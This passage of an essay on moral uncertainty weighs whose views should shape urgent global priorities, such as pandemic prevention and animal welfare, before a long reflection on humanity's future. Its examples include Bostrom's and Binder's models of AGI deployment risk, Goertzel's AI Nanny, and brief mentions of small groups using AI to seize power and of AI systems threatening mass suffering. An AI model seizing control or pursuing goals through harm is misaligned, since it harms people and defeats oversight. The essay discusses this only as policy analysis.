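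Häggström suspects that Bostrom can disown the reckless conclusions whenever somebody objects, by saying that they only follow from one moral view. Bostrom does not endorse that view all things considered, but philosophers ordinarily work out what a single view implies. The designers of a hybrid plan also need this information to know what they would have to offer. Häggström worries about policymakers who read the surgery comparison and skip the qualifications.

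### Views that put suffering first

People who care most about suffering have less reason to regret a delay in settling space, because settlers might take factory farms or worse with them. But they lose if the delay also holds back technology that could end present suffering, such as cheap meat grown without animals, or if it gives a cruel regime time to take control.

In the article that MichaelA quotes, Gloor objected to the option-value argument on the grounds that keeping options open protects these people only where they least need protection. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that careful, compassionate people control the future, in which case a bad decision about settlement would cause 1 unit of suffering, and a 70 per cent chance that they lose control, which would cause 100 units. Leaving the decision to descendants prevents at most 0.3 units on average, because it helps only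 in the first case. Cutting the chance of losing control from 70 to 69 per cent prevents about 1 unit.

Those numbers are invented, and Gloor gives reasons not to dismiss option value. Some risk would remain even after careful reflection, and later people may learn things that change which risks seem largest. They might discover that they could prevent more suffering by acting in the wider universe than by staying at home. But he thinks the option value argument is too weak to make preventing extinction a top priority for someone who gives only a small probability to views that prize very good futures. He sees a stronger case for improving survivors' future, particularly through AI policy and alignment.

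A list of urgent measures that compensated these people would look quite different from one that only guaranteed human incomes. For humans, it would include pain relief, because a cash payment would not help a dying patient whose local hospital has no morphine. A commission convened by *The Lancet* estimated in 2017 that more than 25 million people a year die after serious health-related suffering, mostly in poorer countries. It estimated that closing the global shortage of morphine and similar drugs would cost about $145 million a year if every country could buy them at the lowest prices.

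Most of the suffering that these views count may be nonhuman. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, and about nine in ten are chickens. Alison Mood and colleagues estimated that fish farms killed another 78 to 171 billion fish in 2019. A chicken bred for meat usually lives for about six weeks, so more than 8 billion are alive at any moment, about as many as there are people.

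About 800 million people live in extreme poverty by the World Bank's current measure. If a year on an intensive farm is a tenth as bad for a chicken as a year of extreme poverty is for a person, chickens bred for meat suffer about as much in total as all those people. A welfare floor for every human would then address only half of the combined suffering, and much less than half if fish count too. Nobody knows the right ratio, but it would have to be far below a tenth for the floor to cover nearly all of the suffering. Poverty relief may also increase the number of farmed animals.

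Governments could add minimum welfare standards for farmed animals that ban cages, require slower-growing breeds and make sure fish are unconscious before slaughter. These measures are fairly easy to reverse, so they keep options open. The main obstacle is that they would raise meat prices, which people who care only about humans have little reason to accept. Governments might win these people's support by paying farmers to change and funding research on substitutes that cost less than meat.

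If digital minds can suffer, they would need protection before companies came to rely on them. Rules against deliberately creating suffering minds would require very little sacrifice now, while no business depends on making them.

Preventing futures worse than extinction is probably the most valuable item for these views. Bostrom's model ignores such futures, since every launch in it leads either to death or to a long, good life. Suppose a launch has a 20 per cent chance of causing extinction and some further chance of trapping people in 1,400 years of misery, and that a miserable year is ten times as bad as a good year is good. A 7 per cent chance of that misery would cancel the whole expected gain.

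To reduce this chance, governments could make it harder for any small group to seize power using AI. They could also fund research on AI systems that will not threaten mass suffering to achieve their goals, and agree that any future decision to settle space must include protections for animals and digital minds.

Someone who believes that the future will contain more suffering than happiness may still feel that the urgent measures do not compensate them. On their view, preventing a pandemic saves people from a terrible death but also makes a vast and possibly terrible future more likely. Work on avoiding the worst futures reduces this conflict but does not remove it. They would have to judge whether a plan with a lower chance of disaster is better than the course the world would otherwise take.

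### Views that count all future lives

Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that people who count every possible future life should put safety ahead of speed. On his account, each year of delay in settling space prevents an enormous number of worthwhile lives, but extinction would prevent all future lives. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord's figure for receding galaxies implies that the same reduction is worth a delay of about 50 million years.

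The danger during the wait matters far more than the galaxies that move out of reach. Suppose that threats other than AI have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, which is close to what Ord's estimates imply. This risk reduces the expected future about 5 million times as much as a year's loss of galaxies does. If people wait for 1,000 years without reducing the risk, their chance of surviving is only about 37 per cent. Supporters of this view should therefore want a long wait only if measures against pandemics, nuclear war and other catastrophes work.

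They should also accept some risk from AI if it could protect humanity from those other threats. In the model in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021), people should launch advanced AI when another year of safety work would improve the chance of success by no more than the chance of some other catastrophe that year. Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few per cent could be rational for humanity to take, and he warned that even larger risks would be rational for selfish actors.

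If the yearly risk from other threats is 0.1 per cent, launching AI now carries a 50 per cent risk, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year, Binder's rule gives a wait of about 38 years, until the risk from AI is just under 1 per cent. This assumes that a successful launch would end the other threats. People who care only about those now alive would launch after 9 years, nearly three decades sooner. If medicine raised the average remaining life to 100 years, people now alive would want to wait 17 years. They would want to wait the full 38 years that the long-run view requires only if medicine raised it to about 600 years.

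Medical research has indirect value on the long-run view, because people who expect to live longer have more reason to be patient. It has much less value in itself, because a view that adds up welfare counts it equally whether it comes from new lives or longer ones. According to *Life Extension versus Replacement* (2008), it is also very hard to estimate whether new lives or longer ones would produce more welfare, because adding a century to the average life might change how a society works.

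The long-run view may not be compensated for the money and attention that other urgent aims use up. If poverty relief took funds from pandemic prevention and raised the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point, the loss on this view would equal 500,000 years of delay. The reply is that the money need not come from safety work, because governments spend far more on other things. Working hospitals in poor countries also make it easier to stop an outbreak early. Supporters of the long-run view can reasonably insist that a plan fund its security measures first, since these give them most of what they want.

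### People whom the urgent list offends

Some people would lose from the urgent measures themselves. Opponents of surveillance may want to prevent engineered pandemics and still object to inspectors monitoring laboratories or officials reading scientists' messages. If they think everyone has a right to privacy, then in their view saving lives does not make up for violating it.

Plan designers can do more for privacy advocates by changing the measures than by offering compensation. Cleaner air in public buildings, better masks and faster vaccine production would reduce the damage from a pandemic without monitoring private citizens. These measures may not be enough if a single laboratory can make a pathogen that spreads before anyone notices. Privacy advocates would then have to accept either some inspection or a higher risk of catastrophe, and a plan could offer them only limits on what inspectors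 may collect.

Life extension raises a harder conflict. Some people think that a good human life has a natural length, and others fear a society in which nobody makes way for the young. Bostrom discusses a related "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer brings little benefit. If the extra centuries have no value, the case for taking risks with AI depends on whether AI would improve life before 70. If it would make those years twice as good, the highest risk worth accepting falls from 97 per cent to roughly 50, and if it would make them no better, hardly any risk is worth taking.

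Bostrom rejects the idea that a person can eventually have had enough life. He suspects that people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives even in poor health. It is much weaker evidence on whether people would want to live for centuries, and it does not address objections about what very long lives would do to society.

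One compromise would be to fund cures for particular diseases and leave ageing alone. But demographers have estimated that curing every cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy in a rich country, because many of the people cured would soon die of something else. This compromise would therefore give up most of what life extension could offer people now alive. The alternative is to let each person choose whether to take treatments for ageing, and to give opponents something they value, such as better hospice care and term limits for officials. This would satisfy people who only want to refuse treatment for themselves, but not those who want to live in a society where everyone grows old.

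### People who are sure they already know the answer

Religious believers, committed utilitarians and revolutionaries may think they already have the answers that the reflection is meant to find. Option value gives them no reason to wait, since they do not expect to learn anything that would change their choice.

People who feel sure of their own view may still have a reason to accept a delay if other people also feel sure of theirs. Suppose a group thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of shaping the future if everyone presses ahead now, because many rivals are competing to do the same. If it expects careful reflection to lead most people to the truth, it should also expect many of them to end up agreeing with the group. A delay that raised its chance to 50 per cent would be worth far more than the few centuries lost. In the interview that MichaelA quotes, MacAskill similarly hopes that well-informed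 people with a vast amount of time would converge on the right answer if there is one.

A believer who thinks truth comes through revelation may not trust this process. A plan can offer such people the freedom to practise and preach during the wait, and a promise that nobody else will impose a permanent order on them. MacAskill also mentions the option of dividing the universe among everyone now alive, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and letting people trade their shares. This might satisfy someone who wants room to live by their own faith, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks suffering is terrible wherever it happens, or a missionary who wants to save people in the other galaxies too.

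The hardest case is a powerful government that is sure of its ideology and expects to win a race to advanced AI. By waiting, it could lose its chance to control the future, and a welfare floor or a vaccine programme gives it almost nothing in return. It might accept a guaranteed share of power if it feared that a rival could win instead. Without that fear, probably nothing on the urgent list would change its mind.

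## Who decides which aims count as robust

A hybrid plan can compensate only for losses under the moral views its designers include. If they leave out every view on which animals matter, they will see no loss when rising incomes lead people to eat more caged hens, and so will not compensate for it. Whoever writes the urgent list therefore decides which moral views count. Calling the list robust does not remove this power, because every test of robustness starts from a set of views that someone chose. Several procedures could spread the power more widely, though all have serious faults.

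### Unanimity and large majorities

Under unanimity, an aim goes on the urgent list only if people of every view accept it. This protects people from measures they abhor, but it also lets the holders of any one view veto relief for everyone else. The United States had this problem under its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, which required all 13 states to consent to any amendment. In 1782 Rhode Island blocked a 5 per cent import duty that would have helped to pay the country's war debts by refusing to approve it.

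Agreement becomes less likely when an aim must be acceptable on more views. If an aim has a 99 per cent chance of being acceptable on each of 100 views, and the chances are independent, it will be acceptable on all of them only about 37 per cent of the time. A government with a veto could also sell it. If it cared little about malaria, it could block bed nets until the others paid it to agree.

A two-thirds or three-fifths rule stops a single holdout from blocking relief, but it doesn't measure how much each side cares. In 1893, 60 per cent of Swiss voters approved a ban on slaughtering animals without stunning them, which outlawed the Jewish method. Animal-protection societies had campaigned for the ban, and antisemitism added to its support. Sparing animals pain could easily appear on a list of urgent aims. Most of the people who voted for the ban gave up nothing, while observant Jews had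 to import their meat or go without.

A constitution can protect minorities by listing rights that no majority may override, but this gives the people who write the list power that voting should have spread among all voters.

### A parliament of moral views

A moral parliament is meant to give weight to minority views without letting them block every decision. Bostrom (2009) sketched the idea and called it a kind of metaphor. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) develops it in more detail. A person who is unsure which moral theory is correct imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the probability the person gives it. The delegates bargain, trade votes and suggest compromises before voting.

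Newberry and Ord tentatively favour "proportional chances voting", in which an option with 10 per cent of the votes has a 10 per cent chance of winning. Even a large majority then has a reason to bargain with a small minority, because it wants to keep bad options out of the lottery. To prevent an option with almost no support from winning by luck, Newberry and Ord have the imaginary delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes actually wins.

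Newberry and Ord's example of Kira shows how the same beliefs can lead to different choices, depending on the method used to decide. Kira has to choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40 per cent to a view on which only human welfare matters, 30 per cent to one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10 per cent to one that counts all animals, and 20 per cent to a rule against eating pork. If she follows her most probable theory, she eats the pie, which she would enjoy most. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine, which has a 50 per cent chance. Newberry and Ord think that her parliament would probably choose the curry, because most delegates strongly oppose the pie, a few strongly oppose the clams, and none strongly oppose the curry.

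This helps with a list of urgent aims because it requires no common scale for comparing theories, and a theory cannot gain influence just because it assigns enormous importance to every decision.

Kira can supply her own credences, but humanity has no single set. If planners averaged everyone's credences, popular views would get most of the seats, leaving few for unpopular views that later generations might find obvious. A Roman parliament built this way would have had hardly any delegates for abolishing slavery. If planners used the credences of professional philosophers instead, a small and unusual group would decide how many seats each view gets.

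The voting method also works less well in a real assembly than when one person deliberates alone. Delegates would soon notice that no lottery ever took place, as Newberry and Ord concede. A real lottery would give a party with 5 per cent of the votes a 5 per cent chance of launching a probe that nobody could call back. That makes a lottery reckless for irreversible choices, though it may be a fair way to divide a relief budget.

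### Experts, citizens' assemblies and AI advisers

Governments could ask specialists to write the list. Oregon tried this in 1990, when a state commission ranked about 1,600 medical treatments so that public money could cover the most worthwhile ones for more people. Its formula compared each treatment's cost with its benefit, estimated partly from a telephone survey about how bad various conditions would be. The first ranking put capping teeth above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can kill the mother. The commissioners then moved many items by hand. In 1992 the federal government rejected the plan, partly because the survey reflected what people without disabilities thought about life with a disability.

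The experts probably knew as much about medicine as anyone in the state. Their mistakes came from a formula that ignored the special urgency of saving a life, and from asking the wrong people. Experts are most useful for questions like whether a vaccine works or how fast a risk is growing, and much less useful for deciding whose suffering counts.

A citizens' assembly replaces the specialists with ordinary people chosen by lottery, who hear evidence, discuss it and vote. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended that the country permit abortion, and in a referendum the next year 66 per cent of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly showed that randomly chosen people can deal carefully with a bitter moral dispute. But parliament had set the question, and someone who regards abortion as killing would say that the lottery left out those with the most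 at stake, the unborn.

A global assembly would be very small compared with the world's population. Organisers of the 2021 Global Assembly on climate change chose 100 people by lottery. In a random group of that size, a minority that makes up 1 per cent of humanity, about 80 million people, has a 37 per cent chance of having no members. Organisers can reserve seats by region, sex or income, but they then have to decide which differences between people matter.

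Surveys reach many more people but ask much less of them. Before governments adopted the Sustainable Development Goals in 2015, more than nine million people worldwide took part in a United Nations survey, choosing their six priorities from a list of 16. A good education came first, better healthcare second and action on climate change last. Anyone could vote, so countries with energetic campaigns supplied far more than their share of the answers. The United Nations also wrote the 16 options, so the results could not show how much support other aims had.

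AI systems could advise any of these bodies, as MacAskill wanted them to do during the long reflection. In the 2018 interview that MichaelA quotes, he also considered gradually handing decisions over to AI, perhaps over a very long period. There is some evidence that AI can help people find common ground. Google DeepMind researchers reported in 2024 that British participants preferred group statements written by an AI mediator to those written by human mediators 56 per cent of the time. But a statement that people like may still be wrong, and it may leave out anyone who was not in the group.

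The developers who train an AI adviser influence which arguments it rates as strong. If most governments consult the same two or three systems, they will make the same mistakes at the same time. One safer use would be to have several systems argue for views that no member of the deciding body holds, and leave the members to answer them.

### What Goertzel, Ord and MacAskill propose

The builders of Goertzel's AI Nanny would choose its urgent aims themselves. Other people would get only a kind of veto. The Nanny could not take an action if it predicted that a strong majority would oppose it if they knew beforehand. This rule could prevent unpopular schemes that depend on secrecy, without polling eight billion people about every decision.

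If a strong majority means two-thirds, the Nanny could carry out a plan that 60 per cent of people would oppose, or one that ruined a small minority while everyone else was content. It also has a mandate to help abolish involuntary death, but its instructions would be unclear if two-thirds of people came to oppose that aim. Goertzel suggests that an open, international and democratic project would make its developers less likely to secretly keep control for themselves. Such a project might also write a fairer list of aims, but he does not explain how its members would settle their disagreements.

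Ord sets a standard for consensus but leaves open the procedure for reaching it. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interviewer asked him whether the long reflection would end up looking like ordinary politics. Ord answered that current political debate is very poor. He wants people to track the truth and reach a consensus that they could expect people in a thousand years to accept, rather than a truce that reflects who held power when the two sides stopped fighting.

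The standard helps rule out bad reasons for accepting an aim. If a country accepts an aim only because a stronger neighbour insists on it, its agreement is no evidence that anyone will accept the aim later. But nobody can ask people in the year 3026, and their agreement would mean little if a regime had spent the intervening thousand years teaching them to agree. A better standard would be what later people would accept if they were free to reject it.

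Ord also says he often writes from the "perspective of humanity", which treats all people, past and future, as a single agent making plans. He thinks this perspective is neglected, but that people often shouldn't take it because the differences between people can matter a great deal. Those differences matter when choosing which aims to list as urgent.

MacAskill proposes that once somebody has built human-level AI that pursues the goals people intend, the leading country should invite representatives of every country to a convention. They would have one month to write a constitution covering matters such as space resources and the rights of AI systems. If they needed longer, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate. MacAskill calls the idea radical but thinks it is more feasible than a pause of several centuries. The process could take months, or thousands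 of years if people wanted to do all the thinking themselves.

A month would give each of the 193 members of the United Nations about 75 minutes to speak, even if delegates met for eight hours every day. Countries that arrived with a finished draft would have a large advantage, and the host would be the most likely to have one. The host would also have the strongest position if the talks failed, because it would still control the most advanced AI. In South Africa, by contrast, a failure would have led to a new election.

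MacAskill does not say how the delegates would vote. If each country had one vote, the 97 smallest members of the United Nations would form a majority, although fewer than 5 per cent of the world's people live in them. If votes were weighted by population, India and China would together hold more than a third. Under either rule, many delegates would represent governments their people never chose.

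### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

Governments have already tried to agree on a worldwide list of minimum aims. In 1946 the United Nations set up an 18-member Commission on Human Rights, chaired by Eleanor Roosevelt, and asked it to draft an international bill of rights.

UNESCO, the new UN agency for education, science and culture, wanted to find the philosophical principles behind a list of human rights. According to the anthropologist Mark Goodale's *Human Rights Back to the Future* (The UNESCO Courier, 2018), it sent between 150 and 170 questionnaires to thinkers, institutions and public figures in March and April 1947, along with a list of specific rights to consider. Goodale counts about 60 replies. Havet, the official who ran the inquiry, put the number at about 70 in a letter to Roosevelt that December (*Communication Addressed by the United Nations Educational, Scientific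 and Cultural Organization*, 1947).

The replies included a Confucian account of rights, a Hindu one and a letter from Gandhi. But the British critic Herbert Read doubted that rights existed on a universal scale, and thought it futile to discuss them until people had done something about the cause and cure of sadism. A committee of eight men evaluated the replies in Paris. Seven were European or American, and the eighth was the Chinese philosopher Lo Chung-Shu.

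The committee's rapporteur, the American philosopher Richard McKeon, held that people can agree on actions without agreeing on philosophy, according to the abstract of his *The Philosophic Bases and Material Circumstances of the Rights of Man*. The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain made a similar point. According to Lewis (2019), when Maritain was asked how people had managed to agree on the rights, he answered that they could, "provided no one asks us why". In Maritain's own account, published in 1951, participants at a UNESCO meeting made the remark. Maritain still thought the reasons mattered. He was convinced that only his own justification of human rights was sound, but that people who rejected it could accept the same rights.

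The story of philosophers finding common ground for diplomats is misleading. When the commission discussed UNESCO's report in a closed session in December 1947, most members apparently had not known that the inquiry existed, although Havet described continuous contact between the two staffs. They voted 8 to 4, with one abstention, not to circulate the report to member states or use it in the drafting. The historian Samuel Moyn points out in *On the champions of human rights* that Maritain was not directly involved in making the declaration. In *The Myth of Universality* (2018), Goodale examines how scholars rediscovered the survey in the late 1990s, when it seemed to offer empirical evidence that human rights are universal.

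The diplomats also avoided the question of why. Brazil proposed that the first article describe humans as created in the image of God. The delegates left this out, along with a phrase saying that people have reason and conscience "by nature".

In 1947 the executive board of the American Anthropological Association sent the UN Commission on Human Rights a statement, written largely by the anthropologist Melville Herskovits. The board asked how a declaration of rights could apply to all human beings without just expressing the values of Western Europe and America. It argued that people develop their personalities through their cultures, so respect for individuals requires respect for cultural differences, and that scientists had found no way to rank cultures. Other anthropologists soon objected that this seemed to require tolerance of Nazi Germany, and in 1999 the association endorsed universal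 human rights. Still, the board's original question was a good one, because it concerned who had written the list of rights as well as what was on it.

On 10 December 1948 the General Assembly adopted the declaration by 48 votes to 0, with 8 abstentions. The Soviet Union and five other communist members abstained, mainly because they thought the text said too little about fascism, economic rights and state sovereignty. Saudi Arabia, which objected to the right to change one's religion, and South Africa, which was building apartheid, also abstained. Several of the abstaining governments rejected rights that other countries considered essential.

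Many people had no vote, even indirectly. Egypt, Ethiopia, Liberia and South Africa were the only African members of the United Nations, and South Africa's black majority could not elect its government. Most of the rest of the continent was under colonial rule, as were large parts of Asia and the Caribbean. Britain and France voted while ruling many of these territories. Germany and Japan were under occupation and were not members.

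The final text covers people in colonies, since its second article forbids distinctions based on the status of a person's territory. But it does not include a right of peoples to govern themselves. When the United Nations adopted two binding treaties on human rights in 1966, after dozens of former colonies had joined, the first article of both recognized a right to self-determination. The people without seats in 1948 would probably have asked for that right.

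The excluded countries mostly added rights to the list rather than removing them. In 1993, 171 states reaffirmed the declaration, including its rights to food, housing and medical care. Governments often endorse rights that they violate, so their support is imperfect evidence of what their people think. Still, it suggests that a narrow group can choose minimum aims that others will later accept, and that the larger danger is what the group leaves out. Such omissions can do great harm before they are corrected, since many colonies had to fight for the missing right.

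### Control of the agenda

Voting cannot select an aim that nobody has proposed, and the order of votes can determine which proposal wins. Newberry and Ord describe a version of this problem for moral parliaments. Suppose that three equal groups rank the aims for the first year of a relief budget:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Vaccines | Cash payments | Farm animals |
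| Group 2 | Cash payments | Farm animals | Vaccines |
| Group 3 | Farm animals | Vaccines | Cash payments |

Two of the three groups prefer vaccines to cash, two prefer cash to farm animals, and two prefer farm animals to vaccines. If the first vote is between vaccines and cash, vaccines win and then lose to farm animals. If the first vote is between cash and farm animals, cash wins and then loses to vaccines. The chair can therefore produce any result by choosing the order of the votes, provided everyone votes sincerely.

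A few people can also decide what reaches the main vote. A working group of the Commission on Human Rights voted three to one, with two abstentions, to keep the right to share in the benefits of science as a separate article. If one supporter had changed sides, the vote would have been tied.

One reply is to let anyone who collects enough signatures propose an aim. This would help people the planners had forgotten, but it would not protect minorities, because the Swiss slaughter ban began as such a proposal. Another is to vote on whole packages instead of single aims. Newberry and Ord note that bundling decisions reduces the damage from cycles, since delegates can give way on small matters in return for larger ones. But bundling everything would make the choice too complicated for anyone to make. A practical compromise would be to vote on a few complete budgets, choose the order of voting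 by lot, and let a large minority add a budget of its own.

### The bias towards waiting

If an urgent measure needs a large majority, failure to reach one leaves things as they are. Suppose that 60 per cent of an assembly wants to fund malaria prevention and the rule requires two-thirds. The measure fails, and people go on dying of malaria although nobody voted for that outcome. If the rule instead required two-thirds to refuse the money, the same assembly would fund the programme. The result depends on which option the rule's designers treat as the default.

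In 2006, Bostrom and Ord proposed the reversal test to detect this bias. People who think that a change in one direction would be bad consider whether a change in the opposite direction would be bad too. If they think it would, they should explain why the present level is the best one. For example, ministers who oppose both raising and cutting spending on clean water need a reason to think that the current budget is exactly right.

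Supporters of waiting can reply that the bias is deliberate, because it keeps options open. That is a good reason to make a permanent world constitution hard to adopt, but deaths from malaria are permanent too, so the two decisions need not have the same default. An assembly could require a large majority to adopt the constitution and a large majority to refuse malaria funding.

### Choosing the procedure

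Someone has to choose the procedure first, and that choice may be irreversible too. A convention that gives each country one vote might never change that rule, because the small countries that benefit from it could block the change. A vote on how to vote also needs a rule. Newberry and Ord admit that giving a full account of the moral parliament may be about as hard as solving the problem of ideal governance.

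One answer is that people have never needed a perfect starting point. The Articles of Confederation required the consent of every state for any change, but the delegates who met in Philadelphia in 1787 broke that rule and announced that their new constitution would take effect once nine of the 13 states had ratified it. Rhode Island, which had refused to send delegates, joined in 1790. The new constitution was workable, but it also protected slavery, and enslaved people had no say in it. Successfully replacing a bad procedure can therefore entrench another injustice.

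MacAskill proposes starting with a modest, temporary procedure and letting people with more time and better information choose what comes next, so nobody has to settle the perfect procedure in advance. But as Watts objected, a series of longer and longer constitutions can become lock-in. The first procedure also has an advantage over its rivals, because its winners decide how to hold the second round.

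The regress is less serious if different procedures give the same answer. Planners could put an aim to an elected assembly, a citizens' assembly and a simulated moral parliament, each run by a different organiser. An aim that all three accept, such as vaccinating children, does not depend much on the choice between them. When they disagree, the planners should take the least permanent step that helps. This method would still miss a wrong that all three bodies overlook.

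### Unequal thresholds, appeals and review dates

Designers can set different thresholds according to how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that a measure does good worth G if it is right and harm worth L if it is wrong, and that the probability that it is right is *p*. Adopting it is better than doing nothing if

p × G > (1 − p) × L

which is true when *p* is greater than L ÷ (G + L). If emergency food would do 9 units of good or 1 unit of harm, a 10 per cent chance of being right is enough. A permanent constitution might do 9 units of harm if it is wrong and only 1 unit of good if it is right, since people could still adopt it later. It would need a 90 per cent chance. Vote shares are not probabilities, but the example shows why stopping severe harm should take fewer votes than a permanent commitment. Ord's large supermajority for choices that would close off many others follows the same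 logic.

But people will disagree about what counts as severe harm. In many countries, a large minority regards abortion as killing. If 40 per cent of voters could prohibit anything they considered a severe harm, this minority could ban abortion, and people who think that forcing a woman to continue a pregnancy is a severe harm could use the same rule to lift the ban. The low threshold should therefore apply only to measures that provide something, such as food, vaccines or pain relief, within a fixed budget, while prohibitions should need at least a majority. Animals would lose from this restriction because most of their protections are prohibitions, though a minority could still use its share of the budget to pay farmers to get rid of cages.

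A right of appeal would give people left off the list a way to object. The Commission on Human Rights had no such procedure and decided in 1947 that it had no power to act on complaints. That October the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, submitted a petition about the treatment of black Americans. The American delegation declined to support it, and the commission took no action. Individuals could not complain under the main treaty on civil and political rights until 1976, and then only against countries that had accepted the complaints procedure.

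An appeal body would need members whom the list's writers did not appoint, and the power to force a new vote. It would also have to hear claims on behalf of those who cannot make their own. Wales has a commissioner who speaks for future generations but can only advise public bodies.

Review dates allow for changes in what people care about. Ord says in the 80,000 Hours interview that concern for animals and the environment became part of ordinary morality within about a generation. An interviewer replied that factory farming had grown anyway, so a review would need the power to change budgets. At a review every ten or fifteen years, removing existing relief could require a majority vote, while adding something new could require a smaller share. Designers should also reserve seats at each review for people who had none when the last list was drawn up, as the colonies had none in 1948.
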